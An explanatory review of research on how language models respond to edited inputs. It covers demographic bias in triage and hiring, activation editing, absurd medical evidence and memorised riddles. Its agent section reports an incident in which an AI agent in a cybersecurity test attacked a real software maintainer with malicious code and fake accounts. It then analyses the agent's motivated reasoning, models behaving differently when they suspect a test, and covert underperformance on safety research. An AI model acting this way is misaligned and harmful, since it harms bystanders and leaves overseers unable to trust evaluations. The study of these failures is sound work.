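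In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three models the same symptoms (persistent headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and visual disturbances) and varied the patient's gender and age. One possible cause is idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure around the brain that mostly affects women of childbearing age, so a model should consider it more readily for a 25-year-old woman than for a 65-year-old man. That would justify a different list of possible diagnoses, but not a less urgent referral for the woman, because the condition can permanently damage eyesight and she could still have a brain tumour.

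Housing can be relevant too. A homeless patient with pneumonia may need a hospital bed when someone who could recover at home would not. Omar and colleagues found that models recommended hospital admission more often for homeless patients, and their scoring counts this as bias. The models' recommendations for mental health assessments are harder to defend. Depression is more common among homeless and LGBTQIA+ people, as the researchers acknowledge, but two physicians who reviewed the cases where most models changed their recommendation found no clinical reason for an assessment.

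The people testing a model usually decide which differences in its recommendations are legitimate, sometimes with help from a few clinicians. For medical advice, the bodies that write clinical guidelines are better placed to decide, because they can examine patients' outcomes and consult the groups affected. For example, a model might rate women with chest pain as less urgent than men of the same age because heart disease is less common in women, or because it was trained on the past decisions of doctors, who tend to underestimate the urgency of women's heart attacks. Outcomes can help show whether the lower rating is justified.

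Whether a model appears fair also depends on how fairness is measured. A hospital might check calibration, which here means that women and men given the same urgency level need admission equally often. DeepSeek did well on this measure, with admission rates for women and men differing by at most 1.3 percentage points at any level. But when it gave the two patients in a pair different levels, it rated the woman less urgent more than twice as often as the man, a difference that checking calibration alone would have missed.

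### Do the gaps exceed the effect of a paraphrase?

In many countries, the law forbids basing job and loan decisions on race or sex. Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic published DiscrimEval, an early test of such decisions, in 2023. It inserts a person's age, race and gender into scenarios that require a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan. Anthropic's Claude 2.0 tended to favour women and racial minorities over white men, and to disfavour older people.

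In *Compared to What?*, Yang and colleagues ran 70 of these scenarios on two Llama 3.1 models. They started with a 60-year-old white man and tested 14 changes, each to his race, gender or age. In the larger model, making him Black raised the log-odds of a yes by 1.00 on average, enough to turn a 50% chance into 73%. Making him 100 years old lowered them by 0.72. But when the researchers compared each change with a paraphrase of matching size, none of the 14 had a significantly larger effect in either model. They point out that this doesn't contradict the original result, which came from a different model.

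The comparison also doesn't show that the Llama models are unbiased, because it tested how far the answers moved and not in which direction. Suppose a paraphrase raises the log-odds by 2 in half the scenarios and lowers them by 2 in the rest, while a change of race raises them by 1 every time. The paraphrase moves the answers further, but only the change of race favours a group. The age edits suggest something like this may have happened. Changing the man's age from 60 to 50 is also a small edit, but it moved the larger model's average by only 0.02, so a general reaction to edited text probably doesn't explain a shift of 1.00.

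A similar problem affects the reanalysis of Q-Pain, a 2021 set of 50 cases about pain treatment. In the original study, GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, was more likely to deny treatment to Asian men than to other patients. Yang and colleagues repeated the test on 28 pairs of groups and found five significant differences, none larger than 3 percentage points. In four of the five, a matched paraphrase also had a significant effect. This makes race a less certain explanation, although the two effects could still differ in size or direction. The researchers then tested two newer Qwen3 models and found no significant evidence that the models denied treatment more often to Black or Asian patients than to white patients. With only 50 cases, the test could have missed a small bias.

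The same directional method did detect a gender bias when the two Qwen3 models classified 4,472 people as professors or nurses from professional biographies in the Bias-in-Bios collection. Changing a man's biography to a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, and changing a woman's to a man's raised them by about as much. The effect was equally clear in a second set of 1,724 biographies. Changing the gender flipped only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did, because the models were usually very confident. A bias of this size would matter more in decisions where many people are close to the cut-off.

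### Realistic hiring and an edit inside the model

Selective hiring can produce such a cut-off. Earlier researchers had found that instructions against bias worked well in simple tests, and one large study that included job descriptions found race and gender gaps of only 1–2%. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) added details that a real employer might supply, such as a description of the company's culture or a requirement to be highly selective. Models that had seemed fair in simpler tests then showed gaps of up to 12%.

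When Young and Matthews told models not to let demographics influence their triage, the flip rate rose from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 12.7% to 34.3% for Mistral. They didn't measure noise under the new instructions, so these models may have become less stable in general rather than more sensitive to gender.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness* instead reduces the gaps by editing the model's activations. The method, affine editing, treats the activations at one point in the model as a list of numbers h. It assumes that race or gender corresponds to a particular direction v in the space of such lists. The edit can be broken into four steps:

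1. Find the direction. A common way is to run the model on texts that differ only in, say, gender, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is v.
2. For a new applicant, calculate the projection p = h · v, which measures how far the activations lie along that direction.
3. Choose a target value t that will be the same for everyone, such as the midpoint between the two groups' average projections.
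4. Replace h with h + (t − p)v and let the model continue from there.

In an invented example where each vector has only two numbers, v is (0.6, 0.8). A man's application produces h = (7, 1), and the same application with a woman's name produces (4.6, −2.2). Their projections onto v are 5 and 1, so the midpoint is 3. The edit subtracts 2v from the first and adds 2v to the second, and both become (5.8, −0.6). The model can no longer distinguish the applicants at this point, but the activations keep whatever they represent in other directions, such as experience or qualifications.

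A simpler method, ablation, sets the projection to zero. In this example both groups' projections are well above zero, so ablation would set it to an unusual value and might disrupt the model's other computations. Choosing a value between the two groups avoids this.

Employers that rely on commercial models can't apply this method, because they have no access to the models' activations. The method also removes only what the chosen direction captures, and a CV contains other clues to race and gender. In a hospital, it could make a model fail to change its recommendation when the patient's sex is relevant.

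### Biases that models act on but do not mention

Each of these tests began with an attribute the researchers already suspected. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates the search for others. A language model suggests concepts that might affect a decision. The system then adds or changes each one in the inputs and uses statistical tests to check whether the decisions shift. It discards concepts that the tested model discusses in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, which leaves the influences that someone reading the reasoning would miss.

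The system was tested on seven models and three decision tasks. It found the same race and gender biases in hiring that earlier researchers had found by hand. It also found that Spanish fluency, English proficiency and the formality of the writing affected the models' decisions, although the models' reasoning did not mention them.

Some of these influences are warranted. English proficiency matters for a job answering customers' calls in English, so the model's fault there would be failing to mention a legitimate reason. If the job doesn't involve languages, favouring or penalising Spanish speakers could mean treating applicants differently by ethnicity, even if the model ignores their names. Formality is harder to test because making a letter more formal means rewriting much of it. The comparison would need a matched paraphrase.

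## Evidence in the prompt that conflicts with what the model learned

Most of the edits so far changed facts that a model could get only from the prompt, such as a patient's blood pressure or an applicant's name. A prompt can also contain a document that contradicts what the model learned in training, and then the model has to rely on one or the other.

When evidence in the prompt conflicts with what a model learned in training, the model should sometimes follow the evidence and sometimes follow what it learned. Training data end at some date, so what the model learned becomes outdated. A model trained in 2024 can't have learned that the FDA extended its approval of the breast cancer drug T-DXd in January 2025, so if a hospital puts the FDA's notice in the prompt, the model should follow it. Many services search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers. But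 if the search returns a report that toasters cure high blood pressure, the model shouldn't rely on it.

The right balance between the prompt and what the model learned can even shift within one conversation. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who pastes in a newspaper opinion piece. The model should stick to the text when the user asks for its main argument, but has to draw on what it knows from elsewhere if the user then asks for criticisms of that argument.

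### Clinical trials of bowling balls and mustard gas

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested how far models follow absurd medical evidence. They started with 203 clinical questions, each asking whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. Each question came with the abstracts or full texts of the relevant randomised trials, about two on average, and an answer experts had reached from those trials. GPT-5 mini then replaced the treatment throughout the question and the trial reports, leaving everything else, including the results, unchanged.

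| Replacement | Examples | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Invented word | blirbex, blazik | 203 |
| Another medicine | penicillin, insulin | 203 |
| Everyday object | bowling ball, SIM card | 203 |
| Toxic substance | mustard gas, heroin | 200 |

MedCounterFact has 809 items. If an overdose of a substance can kill, the researchers added "toxic dose" after its name. The toxic set is smaller because GPT-5 mini refused to write three of the items. Nine models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B, answered "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain", with and without the trial reports.

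The researchers' main measure is the evidence adherence rate, the share of answers that match the experts' answer to the original question. Suppose trials found that a drug raised the cure rate, and the edited reports credit a bowling ball with the same result. A model that answers "higher" adheres to the evidence in both versions. That answer is correct for the drug, but for the bowling ball it means the model reasoned as if a bowling ball were a treatment, so a higher adherence rate isn't always better.

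The adherence rate is also an imprecise measure of whether a model follows the evidence. The experts answered "no difference" to 46.3% of the questions, so a model that always gave that answer would score 46.3% without reading any trials. A model that accepted the bowling ball as a treatment but misread the statistics would count as not adhering. Comparing the rates for the real treatment and its replacements is therefore more informative than the rate alone.

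When the models had only the question, they answered "uncertain" more often and matched the original answer less often, which suggests that they could sometimes detect implausible replacements. Once the trial reports were in the prompt, their answers were much the same whether the treatment was a real drug or a poison. No model refused to answer. Telling the models to act as experienced clinicians made no difference.

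The researchers also tried a sceptical prompt, which told the models to question whether the claims were plausible and to lean towards "uncertain" if they were not. "Uncertain" answers became more common, but the models still barely distinguished absurd treatments from real ones. Replacing the real treatment with an absurd one raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average in every model. In tests on two small models, adding a second model's warnings about implausible evidence helped only slightly, as did showing each model the answer it had given without the evidence.

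Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and extra training in reasoning or medicine didn't help consistently. But five of the nine models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the study left out the strongest commercial models, which might respond differently.

### Reasoning traces and the toaster

The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so Mo and colleagues could check whether the models had noticed anything odd. Few openly said they had. One objected that cocaine would not be part of a treatment for HIV and questioned the article's findings. Others reinterpreted the replacement to make it fit. For example, one took a SIM card to be some kind of flat, possibly absorbable material. Many showed no sign of noticing, including one that planned to subtract the percentage for standard care from the percentage for the "ladder" group.

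For everyday objects, partial recognition like that of the SIM card often appeared in more than 80% of responses without the trial reports, but it was much less common with them. For toxic substances, up to 80% of responses with the reports showed no recognition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the responses and agreed with human annotators on 90% of a sample of 70. It missed five of the 19 cases of partial recognition, so the figures may somewhat understate how common partial recognition was.

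The researchers also examined the internal activations of one model, Qwen2.5 7B. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish 50 medical treatments from 50 everyday objects using the model's activations for each term on its own. They then applied the probe each time the word "toaster" appeared in the edited trial reports. After about six mentions, the probe consistently classified the toaster as a treatment. This didn't happen when "toaster" replaced random nouns in unrelated sentences from medical trials, so the medical setting alone can't explain the shift.

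Mo and colleagues describe this as a rapid loss of the model's knowledge of what a toaster is, but the probe cannot show that. A person who reads several pages about a "toaster group" also comes to treat the word as the name of a treatment, without forgetting what a toaster is. The probe may have detected only the word's role in the text. The analysis also covers only one word in a small model.

### Is it a mistake to accept the premise?

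A model could reasonably take the question to be about what the articles report. The question template opens with "Given these studies", and the standard prompt includes an instruction to cite the articles in the answer. If the edited articles report more cures in the bowling-ball group, "higher" accurately describes their results. The multiple-choice format also makes it hard to object, since its definition of "uncertain" covers weak, imprecise or missing evidence but doesn't mention evidence that makes no sense. But the models could give any answer in the free-form version, and they followed the evidence there too.

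How reasonable it is to accept the premise also depends on the replacement. New drugs often have names that sound like "blirbex", so a model that knows nothing about blirbex should go by the trials. Trials sometimes show that an old medicine treats another disease. Even some poisons have medical uses. Arsenic trioxide treats a form of leukaemia, and British doctors prescribe heroin, under the name diamorphine, for severe pain. But if the text says that a SIM card or a toxic dose of cocaine treats a disease, it is far more likely that someone has corrupted the text than that the treatment works.

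The best response would report what the articles claim and warn that something must be wrong with them. An uncritical response would also contain the answer "higher", so the adherence rate can't distinguish the two, and the unchanged answers are weak evidence of a fault. The reasoning traces are stronger evidence, because a model that accepted the premise only for the sake of the question could still have mentioned that a bowling ball is not a treatment. The results of the sceptical prompt are also stronger evidence, because that prompt explicitly asked the models to judge plausibility.

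Mo and colleagues do not say how models should respond to every piece of implausible evidence. The right response depends largely on who reads the answer. A researcher who supplied the articles would notice the bowling ball, but a patient using an automatic document search service may see only the conclusion. Absurd treatments are easier to spot than a forged trial of a real drug, so a model that overlooks mustard gas is unlikely to catch the forgery.

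### When a memorised answer overrides a changed fact

Models also make the opposite error, giving the familiar answer to a well-known problem after someone has changed the facts. In *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* (2025), Soffer and three colleagues altered classic puzzles and medical ethics cases. One puzzle, described in a Mount Sinai press release, is the riddle in which a boy is hurt in a car accident with his father, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy—he's my son!" The usual answer is that the surgeon is his mother. The altered version stated that the boy's father was the surgeon, but some models still answered that the surgeon must be the mother.

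The other case was about parents who refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds. The researchers changed the case so that the parents had already consented, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal. Consent is relevant here, so these models should have changed their recommendation.

In both this case and MedCounterFact, the models kept their answer after an important fact had changed. With the bowling balls, they followed the text over what they had learned in training, while with the transfusion they followed a learned pattern over the text. Counting unchanged answers would not distinguish these errors, and making a model rely less on the text might reduce the first but increase the second.

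Researchers had already found signs of the second error in earlier models. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 and three other models 11 kinds of task under unusual rules. The tasks included adding numbers in base 9, working with a version of the programming language Python that counts from one instead of zero, and judging chess openings in which the knights and bishops had swapped places. In base 9, 35 + 26 is 62 rather than 61, because 5 + 6 makes one nine with two left over.

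A model might fail at such a sum because it didn't understand the new rule, so the researchers added simpler questions to check for this. In base 9, for example, they asked for the number that follows a given one (after 18 comes 20). The models beat random guessing on most of the altered tasks but did consistently and substantially worse than under the usual rules. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that work only under familiar conditions. People used to counting in tens would probably also make more mistakes in base 9, so the drop doesn't show that the models were merely reciting answers.

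### How models from 2026 handle altered riddles

The problem persisted in 2026. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 riddles to remove the trick. One riddle asks which of three doors is safest when they lead to a fire, an assassin and a lion that hasn't eaten in three years. The answer is the lion's door, because the lion must have starved to death. In the altered version, the first room is empty and the lion has gone only three days without food, so the first door is safest.

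Nine models answered each version ten times, averaging 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. To test how well the models knew the originals, the researchers also gave them the first 40% of each one and asked for the rest word for word.

| Model | Correct, original riddles | Correct, altered riddles | Riddles completed almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
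| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

Memorisation appears to explain much of the drop. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. The three models that could complete at most 10% of the riddles lost 17 to 23 points on the altered versions, while five of the other six lost 39 to 63. The sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had memorised as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but lost only 10 points. A model can therefore remember the original and still respond to the change, though the study doesn't show why Gemini's score fell so much less.

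The results don't show how well the same models would do if they could reason at length first, because none used an extended reasoning mode and the prompt asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Some altered riddles also include the question "How is that possible?" about something ordinary, which encourages the listener to look for a trick. In their main analysis, the researchers accepted unexpected answers that made logical sense, so this wording explains only some of the errors.

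The researchers also tested 100 adults, who showed the reverse pattern, answering 50.5% of the original riddles correctly and 80.5% of the altered ones. Fascendini and colleagues take this as evidence that people adapt their reasoning more flexibly. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers left out any riddle that a participant already knew, so the people had no memorised answer to repeat by mistake, whereas the models often did. A fairer comparison would use people who know the riddles well.

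Similar errors occur outside riddles. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found that models stuck to learned patterns in medical questions that depart from textbook cases. The paper likens this to the Einstellung effect, the human tendency to keep using a familiar method when it no longer fits the problem. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) tested three leading models on altered versions of 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which solvers work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from examples. Some of the models' answers could not have followed from the altered puzzle. The models may have remembered the published solutions or fallen back on patterns from better-known languages, but the study doesn't separate these explanations.

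It is still unclear why models sometimes follow the prompt and sometimes follow what they learned in training. Repetition may be the reason, since MedCounterFact's trial reports mention the new treatment many times, whereas an altered riddle may differ from the famous version by a single word. The studies also used different models and tasks, so testing this would require an experiment that varies how often the prompt mentions the change and how famous the original is.

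### A direction that switches between context and memory

Minder and colleagues studied how a model resolves such a conflict internally. They gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", followed by a question about the capital of France. An instruction told the model either to rely only on the context, which makes London the right answer, or to ignore it, which makes Paris right. Pair accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly under both instructions. After training on such examples, the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B reached a pair accuracy of about 90%.

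The two prompts in each pair differ only in the instruction, so the researchers could look for where the model represents that difference. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates the activations. The researchers ran both prompts and copied some activations from one run into the other. In layers 12 to 16, copying the output of the attention components, which bring in information from earlier in the text, was enough to switch the answer between London and Paris. The answer itself formed only later, around layer 24. This suggests that the model first determines which source to use and then retrieves the answer from it.

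The researchers then searched layer 16 for a single direction that encodes this choice. They adjusted the direction until swapping two runs' projections onto it also swapped their answers. They could then remove the instruction from the prompt and set the projection directly, with the same kind of edit that hides an applicant's race or gender from a hiring model. The hiring edit gives every applicant the same neutral value, whereas Minder and colleagues set the projection to 6 to make the model follow the context and −6 to make it follow its memory.

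When the researchers removed the instruction and set the projection by hand, the trained model reached a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% when it received the written instruction. Using the same direction in the version of Llama without the extra training gave a pair accuracy of 73%, far higher than with written instructions. The model therefore seems to have had this direction before the extra training. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. In better-performing versions of the models, the two instructions also produced more clearly separated values along the direction.

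This is strong evidence that the direction can control the choice, at least in these small models from 2024, but the method works best when the model can copy its answer straight from the context. A context stating that (5 + 1)/2 = 7 is easier to follow than one stating that 5 + 1 = 8, which the model has to combine with a further step. The setting also makes the model choose one source over the other, whereas a doctor reading a surprising trial weighs it against everything else known.

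More importantly, someone still has to decide whether to steer the model towards its memory or towards the context. Steering it towards memory might make it more sceptical of the bowling balls, but could also make it ignore the FDA's notice or the parents' consent. Minder and colleagues leave it to future work to have models decide for themselves when to rely on the context. They also did not test whether models use the same internal direction when they judge how believable a document is.

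### Text in the prompt becomes more probable

A sentence in the prompt can affect a model's answer even when the sentence has nothing to do with the question. Earlier researchers had found that a model becomes more likely to produce any word that appears in its context, an effect called contextual entrainment. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) extends this from single words to whole sentences. For each sentence, Liu and Chu calculated the average log-probability of its tokens when the prompt contained that sentence, and subtracted the average when it did not. A positive difference means the model became more likely to repeat the sentence.

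The effect appeared across 26 models, and it also changed the answers the models gave. In one test, the models answered simple factual questions, such as "Which country is Tokyo in?", sometimes after reading another sentence.

| Sentence before the question | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 79.2% | 74.1% |
| True but irrelevant ("Paris is part of France.") | 44.7% | 73.0% | 55.9% |
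| False ("Tokyo is part of France.") | 22.4% | 55.3% | 46.5% |

The false sentence lowered accuracy the most, but a model that answers "France" after reading it may simply have accepted the premise, as with the bowling balls. Any change caused by the irrelevant sentence is unwarranted, because the location of Paris is no reason to change an answer about Tokyo. The base models, which are trained only to continue text, lost far more accuracy than the instruction-tuned ones, which are also trained to answer requests. The instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B lost no accuracy after an irrelevant sentence.

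Larger models were generally less prone to repeat the context. Putting an opinion about an unrelated topic in the context made each token of that opinion about 50 times as probable, on average, in the smallest Qwen3 model and about 28 times as probable in the largest one tested. But the effect of false factual statements grew slightly with model size, so using a larger model is not a reliable way to prevent false statements in a prompt from reappearing in the answer.

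Liu and Chu traced much of the effect to a few attention heads, the individual units within the attention components. They trained switches to find the heads that most favoured the context, then turned off those that mattered for at least half of the 16 types of fact they tested. Turning off these heads, which made up 2% to 4% of the total, roughly halved the entrainment. Turning off the same number at random had almost no effect. With the selected heads off, average accuracy rose from 60.7% to 64.5% on questions that followed an irrelevant sentence and fell by 2.3 points on questions with nothing before them.

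In both of these accuracy tests, the context was of no use and the model had to answer from memory. The results don't show what happens when the context contains the answer and the model's memory is wrong, as with the FDA's notice. Heads that make a model repeat an irrelevant sentence may also help it copy the right answer from a document, so turning them off could make it miss updates.

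## AI agents whose task or target is described differently

A doctor can ignore a model's bad advice, but an agent carries out the steps itself, so it may miss an update and act before anyone has read its reasoning. Agents are also harder to test because a task can run to hundreds of steps, and the effect of a changed fact may depend on when the agent learns it.

### A cybersecurity test that reached real people

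In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested how well AI agents could break into computer systems by having them try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a practice network. The institute gave the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters (UK AISI, *Incident Report*). One agent was Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. In 9 of its 43 runs, it went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

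In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who had no connection with the test, into accepting it. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. The test was partly at fault because its instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended way of getting the data.

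Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if the organisers had invented them. If that mistake caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack.

### Replaying the attack with the truth added

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the run. Long tasks produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the system periodically replaces the transcript with a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers made such a summary of the run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They changed "personas" to "people" and then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was not an authorised target and that the attack would have consequences for real people. Mythos 5 then resumed the task, while another program with no internet access simulated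 the responses to its actions.

The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. The attack rate did not fall as they added clarifications. With all 16, Mythos 5 still prepared or carried out an attack in all 25 replays. But when the researchers questioned the model directly instead of letting it resume, about four clarifications were enough for it to usually answer that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.

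They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 replays. The section repeated that the accounts belonged to real outsiders, forbade any attempt to influence them, and told the model to undo what it had already done. Any of these might have made the difference, but the section added few facts to the clarifications. Mythos 5 seems to have responded much more to the order than to the reasons for it. That is a serious weakness in an agent, because nobody can write a separate prohibition for every bystander it might encounter.

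Like some of the edited tumour-board charts, the edited summary contradicted itself. It placed the maintainer out of scope but still listed attacking the project among the next steps. Keeping the original treatment plan could be the cautious response to a contradictory chart, but here the cautious response was to stop. Because of the contradiction, the replays show only how Mythos 5 handled corrections inside notes that still contained its plan. It might have handled the same facts differently if a user had stated them at the start.

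### Why the timing of the correction may matter

Anthropic's own replays suggest that a correction works better before the attack has begun. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points in the transcript, but in 13% when Anthropic inserted a remark about possible harm to real people into the reasoning the model had already written. When replays started in the middle of the attack or later, the model stopped on its own in 2% of them, and in 5% when the edited transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers.

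Anthropic suggests that the model builds up a kind of "momentum", but the early and late edits differed in content as well as timing. The early edit put the concern into the model's own reasoning, whereas the late one supplied evidence about the target. Researchers would have to insert the same sentence at both points to isolate the effect of timing.

A second experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues also fits the momentum hypothesis. They placed eight models in 100 simulated security challenges, each starting with a summary of earlier failed attempts, and recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

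| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
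| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5 almost never went this far in the new scenarios, but it often continued the attack when it started from Mythos 5's summary. An agent may be less likely to question a plan that is already half carried out than one it has to come up with itself. The two experiments also counted attacks differently, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

The zero for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring than that for Opus 5.5, because GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles and might attack if they were smaller.

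### What a replay can't show about belief

Repeated replays are interventions in Pearl's sense, so they can show the average effect of stating a fact, but not whether the model believed it. Mythos 5 may have accepted that the maintainer was real and attacked anyway, decided that the clarifications were wrong, or never connected them with what it was doing.

The answers to direct questions show that the model could draw the right conclusion from the summary, but not that it had done so while working, because asking about harm draws its attention to harm. The gap between answers and actions also depends on how the question is worded. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they would say that attacking would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, a clear gap remained for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and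 Opus 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues also questioned Mythos 5 after every turn in the 25 replays with all 16 clarifications. The longer it had been attacking, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence doesn't seem to explain this. Opus 5 reviewed the results of Mythos 5's actions without seeing its reasoning. It judged that the results counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 replays, and in favour of a link in one.

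The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model favours conclusions that let it finish the task. They list 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model in the comparison. It often argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. It also sometimes took the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although that was the correct year.

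All the invalid arguments favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. This is suggestive, but the researchers knew that the maintainer was real, and it is easier to overlook a bad argument for a true conclusion. A stronger test would use a task that the model could finish only if the target were real, and check whether its errors then favoured the view that the target was real.

What Mythos 5 believed matters for finding a remedy, but much less for judging the attack. Suppose that attacking a simulated target is worth 1 point and attacking a real person costs 99. If p is the probability that the target is real, the attack is worthwhile only when

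(1 − p) × 1 > p × 99

which means p must be below 1%. An agent that was 90% sure the maintainer was simulated should still have stopped. These values are invented, and the attack was outside the permitted scope in any case.

The same reasoning applies when a prompt falsely describes the setting as safe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. An agent should therefore hold back when its prompt says a target is real, even if that statement is doubtful, but it should not let a statement that everything is simulated outweigh signs that it isn't.

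### When the model suspects a test

These experiments can overstate or understate how often a model would attack real people. The measured rate may be too high if the model attacks because it takes the setting to be a simulation in which no one will be harmed, or too low if it behaves well because it takes the scenario to be a test of its conduct.

GPT-6 Astra illustrates the first problem. In 89% of its runs on the 100 scenarios, its reasoning correctly described the results of its actions as fabricated. Its 32% attack rate is therefore hard to interpret, and Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the replays. Only 9% of Mythos 5's replays included reasoning about whether the results were simulated, so suspicion is a less likely explanation for its behavior. It may still have been suspicious, since a model's written reasoning may omit what influenced it.

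The second problem is that the newer Anthropic models, which attacked far less often than Mythos 5, also raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as intended) much more often. Suppose a model attacks in 60% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never attacks when it does. If it never suspects a test, its measured attack rate is 60%. If a later version has the same tendencies but suspects a test in 95% of runs, its measured rate is 3%. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. The same problem applies to GPT-6 Astra. The AI news publication Transformer reports that it voiced awareness of being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the independent evaluator Apollo Research considered its own tests of the model of limited use for that reason.

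The suspicion is also hard to measure. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45%. The question may have revealed an unstated suspicion or prompted a new one.

An edit can also create suspicion. For example, a model may treat a note stressing that the agent is on the real internet as a reason to doubt it. Discarding the runs in which the model voices suspicion doesn't solve this, because it can distort the attack rate. Suppose a model attacks in 60 of 100 runs both with and without an edit, but the edit makes it voice suspicion in the 40 runs where it doesn't attack. Discarding those 40 leaves 60 attacks in 60 runs, so the edit appears to raise the attack rate from 60% to 100% even though it had no effect on the model's actions.

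A model can suspect that it is in a simulation even when its work is real. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often a model voiced this suspicion in the company's internal traffic. They recommend that testers count harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model thought the situation wasn't real.

### When the stated purpose of a task changes

A tester can also change the stated purpose of an agent's work. Suppose an agent completes 50% of a set of coding tasks when they are described as capabilities research, which aims to make AI more capable, and 30% when the same tasks are described as safety research.

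The agent may be reacting to particular phrases rather than to the purpose. Comparing several descriptions of each purpose would help separate the two. The agent might also be responding to signs that it is being tested, since a request to help a model evade monitoring, for instance, could easily look like a test.

The purpose of a coding task can be relevant to whether an agent should accept it. Some safety research involves work that would be harmful in other settings, such as teaching a model to evade the systems that monitor it. An agent could reasonably decline such a task and explain why. But the purpose doesn't justify accepting the task and then doing it badly without telling anyone.

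The completion rate doesn't show whether an agent openly refused tasks or quietly did them poorly. If the agent in the example refused 40% of the safety tasks and worked normally on the rest, its rate would fall from 50% to 30%. The rate could also fall to 30% if the agent accepted every task and quietly did poor work on some, but then nobody would have any warning. A tester therefore has to count refusals separately from failures.

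Covert underperformance would be especially damaging in safety research. If researchers ask an agent to find ways around a monitor and it secretly holds back, they may conclude that the monitor works. If it openly refused, they would at least know that the monitor was still untested.

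## Telling a refused loan applicant what would have changed the decision

In the tests so far, researchers chose an edit and checked whether the output changed. A counterfactual explanation starts with an output someone didn't want and gives a change to the input that would have produced a different one. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that organisations explain automated decisions this way. In the paper's example, a lender refuses someone with an income of £30,000 and explains that £45,000 would have been enough.

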